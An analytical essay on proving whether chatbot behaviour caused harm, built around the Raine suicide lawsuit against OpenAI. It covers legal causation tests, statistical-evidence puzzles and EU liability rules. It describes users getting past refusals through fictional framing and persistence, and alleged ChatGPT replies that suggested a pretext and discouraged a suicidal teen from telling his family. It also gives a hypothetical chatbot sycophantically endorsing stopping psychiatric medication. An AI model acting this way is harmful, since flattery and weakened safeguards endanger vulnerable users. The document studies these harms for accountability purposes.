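In deliberate evasion, a user disguises a request they know the model has refused, to get the answer anyway. A fictional or academic framing presents the request as part of a story or an assignment. The framing can be a pretext, but people do write stories about suicide, and a teenager might begin with a real essay and end up asking for himself. A persistent user keeps talking, without disguising the request, until the model stops refusing. Someone can also breach the terms of use without affecting any particular reply, for example by signing up without a parent's permission.

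Users can circumvent safeguards through evasion, framing or persistence, but the investigator first has to check what the safeguards were meant to prevent on the date in question. OpenAI's rules required the model to stay in conversations about suicide, so a user who kept describing his despair wasn't circumventing a safeguard. A request for dangerous information could involve circumvention, because the rules still barred the model from enabling self-harm. Some cases may involve no circumvention. The San Francisco Focal reports that in one of the newer suits, a Lebanese father alleges that ChatGPT's dark philosophical discussions led his 15-year-old son to suicide. OpenAI would struggle to blame circumvention for that death unless the log also contains refusals that the boy got around.

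To test a framing, the investigator removes it from the user's message, and from any earlier message that set it up, and generates the reply many times. Suppose the model gives a dangerous answer 90 times in 100 with the framing and 80 times in 100 without it. By the limits given earlier, the probability that the framing made the difference is between 11 and 22 per cent. If the model gives a dangerous answer to the plain request only 5 times in 100, the probability is at least 94 per cent. This test doesn't alter the model, so it avoids the side effects of editing one. Because the wording still matters, several people should write plain versions of the message in the user's usual style.

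A novelist and a desperate boy who send the same words in the same context will get the same range of replies, whatever their motives. Motives matter when someone assigns blame, and so does the source of the pretext. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT itself suggested one. An investigator could replay the conversation from just before that message and count how often the model makes such a suggestion. If Raine adopted the pretext because of the suggestion, the model's behaviour led to his circumvention, and blaming the harm on the circumvention wouldn't clear the model.

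To test whether the user's persistence mattered, the investigator sends the same message at the start of a new conversation and again after the hundreds of messages that originally came before it. If the model refuses only in the new conversation, the length of the exchange made a difference. This result is a poor reason to hold the user solely responsible. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken over long exchanges, so the user's persistence and the model's weakness would both be causes.

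### Breaking the terms of use

A breach of the terms matters causally only if keeping to them would have changed the outcome. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system that investigates accidents among teams of machines and reports breach and causation as separate findings. It can therefore report a breach that did not change the outcome.

OpenAI says that Adam Raine lacked the parental permission its terms require. If he had asked his parents in September 2024, he would have wanted help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar, judging by the early chats that Edelson PC describes. They might well have agreed, and the later conversations could then have gone the same way. The breach made a difference only if they would have refused and he would have obeyed, or if giving permission would have led them to check what he was writing. What they allowed his three siblings to use would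 be some evidence of how they would have responded.

The ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm is a stronger point for OpenAI, because the teenager would not have received most of the disturbing replies if he had never raised the subject. But to comply, he would have had to hide his suicidal state of mind from ChatGPT, even though OpenAI had written rules for how it should respond to suicidal users. He would also not have received the hundred or so referrals to help that OpenAI cites in its defence.

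### When the reply needed both

A user's circumvention and a model's sycophancy can both contribute to the same reply. Suppose researchers run scripted conversations on two versions of a model that differ only in sycophancy. In half the scripts, the user gets past a refusal early on. The researchers count the conversations in which the chatbot later gives a harmful reply, such as advice to hide a plan from family.

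| Harmful replies per 100 conversations | No circumvention | Circumvention |
|---|---|---|
| Less sycophantic model | 1 | 20 |
| Sycophantic model | 10 | 80 |

The company's lawyer starts from the 80 harmful replies and removes the circumvention, which leaves 10. Circumvention therefore accounts for 70 of the 80, or 87.5 per cent. The family's lawyer removes the sycophancy instead, which leaves 20, so sycophancy accounts for 60, or 75 per cent. Both calculations are right, although the shares add up to 162.5 per cent.

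The total exceeds 100 per cent because both lawyers count the replies that needed both factors. Of the 80 harmful replies, at most 10 would have occurred with sycophancy alone and at most 20 with circumvention alone. At least 50 therefore needed both, and removing either factor would have prevented them.

Rothman and Greenland give a similar example with invented rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who both smoke and drink, 75 per cent of cases are attributable to smoking and 67 per cent to alcohol. One case can have several causes, so there is no upper limit on the sum of the shares. They recall that critics overlooked this in the 1970s, when American government scientists proposed that workplace exposures caused as much as 40 per cent of cancers. The critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40 per cent was left. A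 juror told that circumvention accounted for 87.5 per cent of the harm would make the same mistake by concluding that the model could be responsible for at most 12.5 per cent.

Experts can also disagree about whether the factors reinforce each other. *Differential Etiology* (Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, 2021) describes two standard benchmarks. One adds the extra risk from each factor to the baseline, which here gives 1 + 9 + 19 = 29 harmful replies per 100 conversations. The other multiplies the baseline by the relative risks of 10 and 20, which gives an impossible 200 per 100. The actual figure is 80, so an expert using the additive benchmark could say that the factors reinforce each other, while one using the multiplicative benchmark could say that they weaken each other. The additive benchmark is the right one for estimating how many harmful replies a company could have prevented,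 because prevention depends on numbers of replies, not ratios.

The table also shows why a company that tests only with cooperative users will underestimate the harm its model does with other users. Sycophancy adds 9 harmful replies per 100 conversations when users are well behaved and 60 when they get past a refusal. If users get past a refusal in 5 per cent of conversations, sycophancy adds about 12 harmful replies per 100 overall, and if they do so in half, it adds about 35. As Rothman and Greenland point out, the strength of a cause depends on how common the other conditions it needs are.

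### The sufficient-cause model

Kenneth Rothman's sufficient-cause model is a convenient way to describe such combinations. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce the outcome, and each condition is a component cause. Flipping a switch lights a lamp only if there is power, good wiring and a working bulb, but people call the switch the cause because it usually comes last.

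The components can act years apart. In another of Rothman and Greenland's examples, a head injury permanently damages someone's balance, and many years later the person falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice are parts of the same causal mechanism. A training decision and a message that a user sends a year later can also be parts of one mechanism behind a chatbot harm, so coming last doesn't make the message the only cause.

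The 80 harmful replies in the hypothetical experiment could come from four kinds of mechanism, and each kind also includes conditions that nobody has identified.

| Does the mechanism include sycophancy or circumvention? | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Sycophancy only | 9 |
| Circumvention only | 19 |
| Both | 51 |

Removing sycophancy prevents the 9 harmful replies that needed only sycophancy and the 51 that needed both factors. Removing circumvention prevents the 19 that needed only circumvention and the same 51. This breakdown assumes that neither factor ever prevents a harmful reply and that no conversation contains two mechanisms that could each produce one. If some conversations would have produced the reply with either factor alone, more than 51 needed both, possibly as many as 60.

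Asking which factor caused most of these replies is a bad question, because both were necessary and neither was enough. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with chickens that get yellow legs, a trait that requires both certain genes and a diet of yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic, because the birds differ only in strain and only one strain gets it. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others a different kind, will think it comes from diet, because that is what varies on that farm.

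The same thing could happen with chatbots. A company that watches millions of users talk to one model might blame the users because harmful replies go mostly to people who get past refusals, while a researcher who runs one script on several models might blame the training because the sycophantic ones do worse. It would be more useful to ask whether the reply would have occurred without each factor, and who could have removed that factor.

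Du and Chen use a measure of responsibility from computer science that fits this approach. A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the factor decisive. If a reply needed both sycophancy and circumvention, each is already decisive, so k = 0 and each has a degree of 1. If either alone would have been enough, each becomes decisive only once the other is removed, so k = 1 and each has a degree of 1/2. The degrees aren't shares of a total, so they don't have to sum to 1.

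### Listing and eliminating rival causes

In suits over drugs and chemicals, an expert for the plaintiff often uses differential etiology to argue that the defendant's product is the most likely cause of an injury. The expert confirms the diagnosis, shows that each suspected cause can produce the condition ("ruling in"), and then excludes as many of the other causes as possible ("ruling out").

The reasoning works well when there are few other possible causes or when the suspected causes can be tested repeatedly. If someone had two healthy legs before a car crash and a broken one after it, we can identify the cause without statistics. An allergist can withdraw suspected foods and reintroduce them one at a time. Neither condition holds for suicide, which has many possible causes and can't be repeated.

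Sanders, the statistician Philip Dawid and their colleagues think that courts often mistake differential etiology for logical deduction. They say that lawyers invented the method and that scientists hardly know the term "specific causation". They counted more than seventy cases in which courts repeated the phrase "standard diagnostic techniques" without explaining how an expert should rule anything out. The first two steps are based on science, but the third is often based only on the expert's judgement.

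One difficulty with identifying a cause by ruling out others is that some causes are unknown. Suppose cause A accounts for 35 per cent of cases of a disease, cause B for 25 per cent, and unknown causes for the other 40 per cent. Ruling out B raises A's share only to 35/75, or 47 per cent, but A seems certain if the expert ignores the unknown causes. In *Milward*, a lawsuit over benzene and a rare leukaemia, the judge excluded the plaintiff's expert partly because 70 to 80 per cent of such leukaemias have no known cause. Likewise, ruling out bullying, drugs and a recent break-up does not show that a chatbot caused a suicide.

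A more basic mistake is treating causes as rivals when they may have worked together. In a case about the cholesterol drug Lipitor, an expert for a woman with diabetes put the relative risk from the drug at 1.6, but conceded that the relative risk was over 5 for her body mass index and 12 for her weight gain as an adult. The court excluded the testimony, and Sanders and colleagues think that a plaintiff in this position can hardly show that the drug was the only cause.

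But her weight doesn't by itself make it less likely that the drug contributed. If the drug multiplies everyone's risk by 1.6, the excess fraction is 37.5 per cent for heavy and thin women alike. If it adds the same absolute risk for everyone, its relative risk is smaller among heavy women. In invented figures from Sanders and colleagues, for example, oestrogen quadruples the risk of cancer of the womb lining for women who aren't obese and doubles it for women who are. An expert therefore needs the relative risk among people who share the rival cause, which a list of the strongest rivals doesn't include.

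The American Law Institute's *Restatement* of tort law, an influential summary that many courts follow, draws a similar distinction. It describes a patient who has seizures after a head injury and a later vaccination. If these are competing explanations, a jury has to decide which one the evidence better supports. If they can interact to produce seizures, each may be a factual cause. An investigator who lists a user's depression and a chatbot as alternative causes has assumed, without testing it, that the two did not interact.

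One federal judge came closer to the right question in litigation over testosterone drugs. The judge required the expert to give a reliable basis for thinking that the drug was a substantial factor and that the other possible causes were unlikely to have been the *sole* cause. This wording allows for causes that work together, though Sanders and colleagues fairly complain that courts using this approach often fail to examine the evidence seriously.

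### The rivals in *Raine*

In a November 2025 post explaining its approach to these lawsuits, OpenAI said its response included "difficult facts" about Adam Raine's mental health and life circumstances. An investigator would have to consider at least his earlier illness, any medication, his family circumstances and what else he was reading or watching.

**Earlier illness.** If he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, as OpenAI says, no honest expert could rule out this explanation. His parents' lawyers at Edelson PC say he was full of optimism when he began using it. Even a long-standing condition couldn't alone explain the timing of the crisis. Something must have changed, whether the course of the illness, his circumstances or the chatbot. Medical and school records from before September 2024 would show whether he was already getting worse. A decline would make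 the illness more plausible as the sole cause, while stability would suggest that it led to the crisis only in combination with something else.

Some medicines carry warnings about suicidal thoughts, and courts have heard claims on that basis. Sanders and colleagues describe litigation over Neurontin, an epilepsy drug, in which the plaintiffs relied on a proposed effect on brain chemistry and on studies linking such drugs with suicide. Timing is the best test of a drug's role. Pharmacy records and messages would show when a person started a drug or changed the dose, and a drug first taken after the crisis began can't have started it. A change of dose shortly before the crisis would be a serious candidate for its cause, either instead of the chatbot or together with it.

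**Family circumstances.** According to Edelson PC, he told ChatGPT that his grandmother and his dog had recently died and that he felt no emotion about it, so bereavement could have contributed to his despair. He also wrote that he acted and lived mainly for his family, which suggests that they were protecting him. If so, replies that discouraged him from confiding in them could have done more damage than the same replies to someone with a hostile family. The lawyers chose these passages, and the full log may give a less flattering picture of life at home.

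**Other media.** His phone and computer should show whether and when he found the same information through search engines, forums or videos. If he had already found it there, ChatGPT's factual answers may have changed little. That reasoning doesn't apply to its more personal replies, such as the one urging him not to leave a sign for his family, because no website could have given him those.

Even with a complete list, deciding which background risks should count as rival causes is a policy question. Sanders and colleagues note that courts may decide to disregard a plaintiff's innate risks, or others within the normal range of human variation that a product should safely accommodate. Lonely or depressed teenagers seem well within the range of users a company should expect for a general-purpose chatbot. If a court disregards a teenager's depression, it is making a decision about responsibility,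 and an expert shouldn't present that decision as a finding that the depression had no effect.

### Misuse, superseding cause and comparative fault

California law doesn't require the defendant to be the only cause of a harm. As *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains, the state's supreme court held in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991) that causation in negligence depends on whether the defendant was a substantial factor in bringing about the harm. OpenAI could therefore lose even if a jury found that Adam Raine's conduct was also a cause. The company can use three further legal ideas to avoid losing or to limit what it pays.

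A manufacturer generally has to allow for misuse it could reasonably expect, such as people standing on a chair, but not for every strange thing a buyer might do. The parents have a strong argument that their son's use was foreseeable, because OpenAI had written rules about suicidal users and, by the parents' account, its moderation system was flagging his messages.

OpenAI's best reply would be to concede that it expected suicidal users and some attempts to get around refusals, but maintain that it took reasonable precautions against both. This would be persuasive if the log showed the model firmly refusing several times and the user then disguising the request in increasingly elaborate ways, and if the model nearly always refused the plain requests in a replay. It would be much weaker if the model answered most of the plain requests or had suggested the disguise.

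Courts have barely begun to settle how much misuse a chatbot company must anticipate. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) treats the duty to identify likely misuse as a core open issue. The best-known ruling so far is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over the death of a 14-year-old who used the companion app Character.AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims, and accepted that the app could be a product and that the defendants owed a duty of care. The boy had got around his parents' confiscation of his phone before his last conversation, but this didn't defeat the claims at that stage. The judge was deciding only whether the mother had pleaded a valid case, and assumed for that purpose that her allegations were true. The ruling doesn't bind California courts.

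A **superseding cause** is a later act so independent or extraordinary that the law stops holding an earlier wrongdoer responsible, even though the earlier wrong was still a but-for cause. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's suicide because they saw it as a free and deliberate act. OpenAI can argue that a young man with a long history of suicidal thoughts made his own decision, after bypassing safeguards and ignoring many suggestions to seek help.

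The parents can answer that an act doesn't supersede a company's negligence if the company should have guarded against that act. Nobody would excuse a hospital for leaving a suicidal patient unattended on the ground that the patient then chose to harm himself. But a hospital has accepted the patient into its care, and OpenAI will presumably deny having any such relationship with a user. The parents can also point to ChatGPT's replies. If ChatGPT helped form the user's decision and discouraged him from letting anybody interrupt it, his act wasn't independent of the company's product.

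Under comparative fault, a California jury can divide responsibility among those at fault and reduce the damages accordingly. OpenAI prepares for this in its pleading by blaming both Adam Raine and other people. This may be its most useful defence, because it can reduce the damages even if the causal claim succeeds. The parents will say that the law judges a sixteen-year-old by what can be expected of someone his age. They can add that a suicidal person's failure to protect himself is why the safeguards were necessary.

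Percentages of fault must add up to 100, unlike causal shares. Suppose a jury values the loss from a death at $10 million and assigns 60 per cent of the fault to a company and 40 per cent to the user. The company pays $6 million, even if the death would not have happened without its conduct. The jury has compared how badly the two behaved and how much each contributed; it hasn't found that the company caused 60 per cent of the death. An expert who offers the 75 and 87.5 per cent from the invented experiment as a guide to dividing fault has confused causal shares with shares of fault.

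### How people choose between the user and the AI

Jurors will make these judgements, so it helps to know how ordinary people choose among several causes. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with just under 700 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read a short story in which a user and an AI system both contributed to hacking bank accounts. They then rated the user and the system from 0 to 100 on how far each caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each of them.

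In the first study, 50 people read that a user had told an AI to make money and that the AI had decided by itself to hack accounts. They gave the AI an average causal rating of 80.4 and the user 42.2. These ratings add up to more than 100, so people don't seem to think of causation as a fixed quantity to divide between the AI and the user.

The second study varied how much the AI decided for itself. When the user had explicitly told it to hack the accounts, the order reversed, and the user scored 82.0 and the AI 62.2. When the AI chose both the goal and the method, it scored 78.1 and the user 48.0, about the same as when it had chosen only the method.

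When the user had ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely without the user as without the AI, yet they rated the user as much more of a cause. Their ratings must have depended on something besides the but-for test, probably on who had intended the harm and who was free to do otherwise. In the third study, which swapped the roles, participants rated a human who carried out the hacking on an AI's instructions as the greater cause, although they had also blamed the human when the human instructed the AI.

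The fourth study added the developer, who had either ignored worrying test results or failed to run the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause. Mentioning the developer hardly changed the AI's causal rating but lowered the user's, especially when the user had given only the harmless instruction to make money. Whether the developer had ignored the results or skipped the tests apparently made little difference.

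This comparison is weak because Carro and Lagnado did more than add a developer. The new story also described the developer's misconduct and, in the version with the harmless instruction, said that the user had left the AI unsupervised. Mentioning a blameless developer might have had less effect. In the fifth study, splitting the AI into a language model and a separate tool that carried out its plans also reduced the user's rating in the harmless version, from 50.9 to 25.0. Adding any participant to the story may therefore make the user seem less important.

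The results suggest that each side in *Raine* will benefit from describing the same log differently. OpenAI's account of a user who knowingly broke the rules resembles the story in which the user ordered the hacking. The parents' account, of a boy who came for help with homework and a chatbot that drew him in, is closer to the story with the harmless instruction. The parents also have reason to emphasize the company's decisions, because attention to a careless developer may lead jurors to blame their son less.

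These bank-hacking stories differ from suicide cases, however. The user was not the victim, was not a child and was not ill, and the AI acted on the outside world instead of talking to someone. Sympathy for a dead teenager could lower the user's rating much further, while the belief that suicide is a free choice could raise it. Unlike jurors, the participants also answered alone and online, without hearing evidence, receiving a judge's instructions or having to persuade eleven others.

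## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to assign blame

Even if an expert could show that sycophancy probably caused a death, a jury might hesitate to hold the company responsible. Textbooks usually describe the civil standard of proof, "more likely true than not", as a probability above 50 per cent. But courts have rejected claims that seem to pass this test, because the evidence consisted only of proportions. Relative risks and replay results are proportions too, so the same objection could defeat a claim about a chatbot's training.

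### The puzzle of statistical proof

In February 1941, Betty Smith was driving in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when an oncoming bus forced her to swerve into a parked car. The bus didn't stop, she didn't see it clearly, and there were no other witnesses. Only Rapid Transit ran a bus line on that street, so the bus was more likely to be theirs than a private or chartered one. She sued the company and lost, and the state's highest court upheld the decision. The judges granted that "perhaps the mathematical chances somewhat favour" her claim, but added, "This was not enough." In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, the philosopher Martin Smith points out that she should have won by the usual reading of the civil standard.

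Her case inspired a thought experiment called Blue Bus. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two versions of it. In one, an eyewitness who is right about 70 per cent of the time says that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, nobody saw the bus, but the company owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area. A court would accept the eyewitness's evidence and usually refuse to rely on the ownership figures, even though the risk of a mistake is 30 per cent either way.

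The gatecrasher case is more extreme. A thousand people attend an event at a stadium, but only ten bought tickets. The organisers sue John, knowing only that he was there. The probability that he gatecrashed is 99 per cent, but a verdict against him seems wrong. The organisers could use the same evidence to win against everyone in the stadium, including the ten who paid.

Most people share the courts' reluctance. Smith's *Civil Liability and the 50%+ Standard of Proof* cites a 1992 experiment in which an overwhelming majority of mock jurors refused to find a defendant liable on evidence like this. A higher threshold wouldn't resolve the problem, because people still object when the company owns 95 per cent of the buses, yet they accept an eyewitness who is less reliable than that. They seem to object to the kind of evidence rather than to its strength.

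### What bare statistics might lack

Philosophers who defend the courts usually rely on the premises that a verdict needs evidence with some feature besides high probability, and that bare statistics lack this feature. They often call evidence that has it "individualised", because it concerns the particular case and not just a group to which the case belongs. Enoch and colleagues warn that this word only renames the problem until someone explains what the feature is.

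Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, proposes that a causal connection to the disputed fact makes evidence individualized. In Thomson's version of the puzzle, a weaving taxi causes an accident in a town where Red Cab runs six of every ten taxis. If a witness says the taxi looked red, the taxi being red would explain why it looked red. If Red Cab had held a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party would help to explain the accident. Red Cab's share of the taxis neither explains the accident nor results from it.

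Thomson accepts some numerical evidence. If an organisation's workforce has a very different racial make-up from the local population, a rejected applicant can use those figures, because an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection. Thomson thinks a causal connection matters because a verdict shouldn't be right merely by luck. Someone who holds five of a hundred lottery tickets will probably lose, but nobody can know in advance that they will lose without a guarantee, such as having seen the seller destroy the ticket stubs.

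The first premise is too strong in this form, because courts sometimes properly rely on testimony that has no connection with the facts. Martin Smith imagines a witness who, out of spite, blames Blue Bus for an accident that another company's bus caused. If nobody gives the court a reason to doubt her, it can reasonably find Blue Bus liable, even though the verdict is mistaken.

Enoch and colleagues suggest a different feature, which they call sensitivity. A finding is sensitive if the court would probably not have reached it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to someone else, the eyewitness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70 per cent of the buses. Similarly, someone can know that her lottery ticket lost by checking the result in the newspaper, but not by relying on the odds, even if both methods are equally likely to be wrong.

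Smith's reply uses the case of Joe, whom the police catch carrying a television from a shop during a riot. People carried out a hundred televisions, and only one had been paid for. Suppose Joe stole his television, and did so only because he noticed the looting. If he hadn't stolen it, he would have left without one, so the evidence against him is sensitive to his guilt, but it still isn't enough to convict him. Worse, the court can't tell whether the evidence is sensitive without first deciding whether he is a thief, so sensitivity can't guide its decision. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* (2015) adds the objection that both accounts make it impossible to convict an innocent person without anyone being at fault.

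Enoch and colleagues doubt that the law should care about knowledge for its own sake. They ask whether you would rather your children lived under criminal courts that convict only on sensitive evidence or courts that convict fewer innocent people. Almost anyone would choose the second. Their practical reason for distrusting statistical evidence is its effect on incentives. If a court will find against John on statistics whether or not he buys a ticket, the threat of a lawsuit gives him no reason to buy one.

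Smith proposes that a verdict requires "normic support". Evidence normically supports a claim if, given the evidence, the claim's falsehood would need more explanation than its truth. If the eyewitness is wrong about the bus, there must be a reason, such as bad light or a grudge, but no explanation is needed if the bus happens to be among the 30 per cent that belong to other companies.

This test may exclude too much. Smith concludes that it rules out a DNA match when the police found the suspect only by searching a database. Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, argues that if it does, it also rules out virtually every other kind of evidence used at trial. Blome-Tillmann, in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, offers a counterexample and concludes that normic support doesn't explain our reluctance either.

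The philosopher Sarah Moss holds that legal proof requires knowledge, and that a juror knows something only if they can rule out the relevant alternatives. John may be one of the ten people who paid, and the juror can't rule this out from the ticket figures. In a civil case, the juror needs to know only that the claim is probably true, but even this requires taking seriously the possibility that the defendant is an exception.

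It is hard for Moss to say which alternatives are relevant. If the possibility that John paid is relevant only because the evidence against him is statistical, Moss's account assumes what it should explain. The first premise is also doubtful, because a jury that believes a convincing liar may have done its job properly even though it doesn't know that the defendant is liable. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* (Enoch et al.) calls this kind of attachment to knowledge "knowledge-fetishism".

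A minority reject the first premise. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that even if statistics lack some feature that knowledge requires, they may still be enough to establish legal responsibility. Ross (2021), in *Justice in epistemic gaps*, defends the narrower view that statistics should sometimes be enough. Ross draws on lawsuits over medicines and industrial negligence, in which an injured person can identify a group of possible wrongdoers but can't show which of them caused the harm. Leaving that person without compensation can be a serious injustice.

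The usual objection is that Blue Bus, which owns 70 per cent of the buses, would have to pay for every accident without a witness, while its competitors would pay for none, however badly they drove. This objection is good in the bus case but weaker when the statistic describes the harm done by the defendant's own product.

### Three files on one incident

A hypothetical case shows where these accounts disagree about chatbots. A man with bipolar disorder told a chatbot that he thought he should stop taking his medication, and the chatbot agreed. Two weeks later he was in hospital with mania. His family claims that the model's sycophancy caused this, and the comparison is with a less sycophantic version of the same model. An investigator might have any one of three hypothetical files.

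The company had randomly assigned the two versions to a large number of people with the man's diagnosis. Users of the more sycophantic version went into hospital with mania three times as often. The man used that version, but nobody has his conversations, so the only evidence of causation is the relative risk. The probability of causation is at least 67 per cent by the formula for the excess fraction.

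The investigator has only the log up to the chatbot's reply. On replay, the original model endorses stopping the medication in 90 of 100 replies, and the less sycophantic copy does so in 10. The probability that sycophancy caused the reply is therefore at least 89 per cent, but the investigator has no evidence of whether the man then stopped taking his tablets.

The full log gives evidence that the chatbot changed its advice to match the patient's opinion and that he acted on that advice. He first asked whether he could stop taking his tablets, without giving an opinion. The chatbot told him to speak to his psychiatrist, and he said he would do so at Friday's appointment. The next day he wrote that he felt cured and thought he should stop, and the chatbot agreed. That evening he told it that he had cancelled the appointment because of its answer, and pharmacy records show that he collected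 no more tablets.

| What a verdict requires | Relative risk of 3 | Replay | Both, with the full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causal connection | Arguably met | Not met | Met |
| Sensitivity | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Normic support | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Ruling out relevant alternatives | Not met | Not met | Met if other causes have been checked |
| A probability above 50 per cent | Met | Not met | Met |

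The accounts disagree only about the first file. Anyone who thinks probability suffices can blame the company's model for the man's illness. The sensitivity test doesn't permit this, because the relative risk would still have been 3 if he was one of the people who would have become manic anyway. He could have been, since people with bipolar disorder do relapse, and Moss would count that as an alternative the juror can't rule out.

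Thomson's account is harder to apply. The model's sycophancy would explain both the extra hospital stays in the trial and this man's stay, just as an intention to discriminate would explain both the hiring figures and one rejection. A company's share of the buses wouldn't explain an accident in this way. But Thomson also requires the evidence to guarantee that sycophancy harmed the man, which the relative risk doesn't do.

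The file is stronger than the evidence in Blue Bus, where nobody knows whether the defendant's bus was involved. The man certainly used the company's product, and the only question is whether its sycophancy made a difference. The incentive argument also favours the family, because the company could have lowered the relative risk by training the model differently, whereas John couldn't have changed the number of gatecrashers by more than one.

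On any of the accounts, the replay alone is not enough to blame sycophancy for the man's illness, because the chance that the reply affected him could be close to zero. The file does support the narrower claim that sycophancy produced the reply, but less directly than individualised evidence would, because the replay yields only a pair of rates, even though it uses the man's own words. As many as one in nine of the original model's endorsements might have occurred without the sycophancy. If the reply he received was one of these, the replay would have given the same rates, so the finding isn't sensitive. The doubt would nearly disappear if the less sycophantic copy never endorsed stopping in thousands of attempts.

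The third file meets every test because of the log, not because it combines two numbers. The chatbot's answer changed when the man's opinion did, which is evidence of sycophancy in this conversation. His plan to wait until Friday suggests that he would have waited without the reply, and in his message that evening he explained why he changed the plan. He may have been crediting the chatbot with a decision he had already made, but the company would need some evidence for that. The investigator should also check for other triggers, such as a new antidepressant or tablets he had missed before the conversation.

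In *Raine*, the public has nothing comparable to the first two files, and has only excerpts of the third, chosen by the two sides. Those excerpts are individualised evidence of what ChatGPT wrote and how Adam Raine responded, but they show much less about why the model wrote it.

### How civil courts handle uncertain causes

Not all American courts explain the civil standard of proof as a probability. Smith cites a survey of standard jury instructions in 47 jurisdictions, 21 of which used phrases such as "more probable than not". Another 17 used more neutral language about the weight of the evidence, and the remaining nine used both or were unclear. A jury told only about the weight of the evidence is freer to reject a bare statistic.

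Courts also apply the standard separately to each element of a claim. A family that shows a 60 per cent probability of a defect and a 60 per cent probability of causation should win, even though the probability of both is only 36 per cent if the two are independent. But causation is a single element, so the probabilities of its separate links still multiply.

Smith argues that if plaintiffs can't win with bare statistics, defendants shouldn't be able to either. Suppose an eyewitness who is right 70 per cent of the time says that the bus was blue, in a town where only 10 per cent of buses are. The probability that it was blue is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 21 per cent. Smith would still let the plaintiff win if the company's only defence were the ownership figures. This conclusion is radical, and a judge who wants to avoid mistakes has good reason to resist it. But the argument does show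 that a company can't consistently reject a relative risk of 3 as mere statistics and then use a relative risk of 1.3 to dismiss a detailed log.

**The substantial-factor test.** California's standard jury instruction describes a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial. It must normally also pass the but-for test, meaning the harm would not have happened without it, except where independent causes were each enough to produce the harm.

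The test defines what kind of contribution counts, but the plaintiff still has to show that the contribution probably happened. California's supreme court relaxed this requirement for asbestos in *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997). Since nobody can tell which fibres caused a cancer, a plaintiff can win by showing that exposure to the defendant's product was a substantial factor in the total dose, and so in the risk. A family could argue that months of flattering replies add up in a similar way, but the comparison is weak because doctors know far more about the effects of asbestos than anyone knows about the effects of flattery.

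**Screening of experts.** A judge decides whether the jury will hear an expert. In federal courts, the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. California judges exclude speculative opinions under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). California also requires new scientific techniques to be generally accepted among the relevant scientists, under *People v. Kelly* (1976).

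OpenAI could use that last rule to challenge a replay on an altered model, since no scientific community has yet agreed on how to do one. A psychiatrist's opinion based on the transcript may face less resistance because it involves no new technique. A jury could therefore hear the less rigorous evidence but not the results of the experiment. Lawyers who want to use a replay should publish the method and have others test it long before the trial.

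**Market-share liability.** In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed cancer or other conditions after their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy. Many couldn't find out which company had made the pills. California's supreme court allowed them to recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share, unless it could show that its pills weren't involved. Market share hadn't been enough for Betty Smith, but it was enough here because all the manufacturers had sold the same drug.

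This rule rarely helps chatbot users, who generally know which company's product they used but are unsure whether it harmed them.

**Proportional liability** deals with doubt about causation by multiplying the damages by the probability of causation. Suppose 100 families each lose $1 million, and the probability that a company's chatbot caused each loss is 40 per cent. Under the ordinary rule the company pays nothing, although it probably caused about 40 of the losses. Under proportional liability it pays $40 million. If the probability is 67 per cent, the company pays $100 million under the ordinary rule and $67 million under proportional liability.

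The proportional rule gives the company a better incentive overall, but it pays every family the wrong amount. It requires a single probability, but a relative risk of 3 is consistent with any probability from 67 to 100 per cent. American courts seldom use the rule, except in some medical cases involving a lost chance of recovery.

### The EU's presumptions

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive takes another approach. Under Article 10, the injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but in certain situations a court must presume some of these facts until the company disproves them. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm.

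| What the injured person establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as the court required | The defect |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | The defect |
| An obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage | The defect |
| The product was defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect | The causal link |
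| Proof is excessively difficult, especially for technical or scientific reasons, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In the first of the three invented files, the family might well qualify for the last one, because they have no log and can't examine the model, and a relative risk of 3 makes the causal link likely. The court would then expect the company to produce better evidence, for example that the man had stopped his medication before he asked the chatbot. Using a statistic to shift the burden of proof, rather than to settle the case, seems sensible because the company usually has the logs and the weights and is better able to find out what happened.

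The family with only a replay would have a weaker case. They could argue that a model that so often tells people to stop their medication is probably defective, but they have no evidence that it made the man ill. The presumption for typical damage could also fail in a suicide case, since researchers haven't shown that sycophancy typically leads to suicide.

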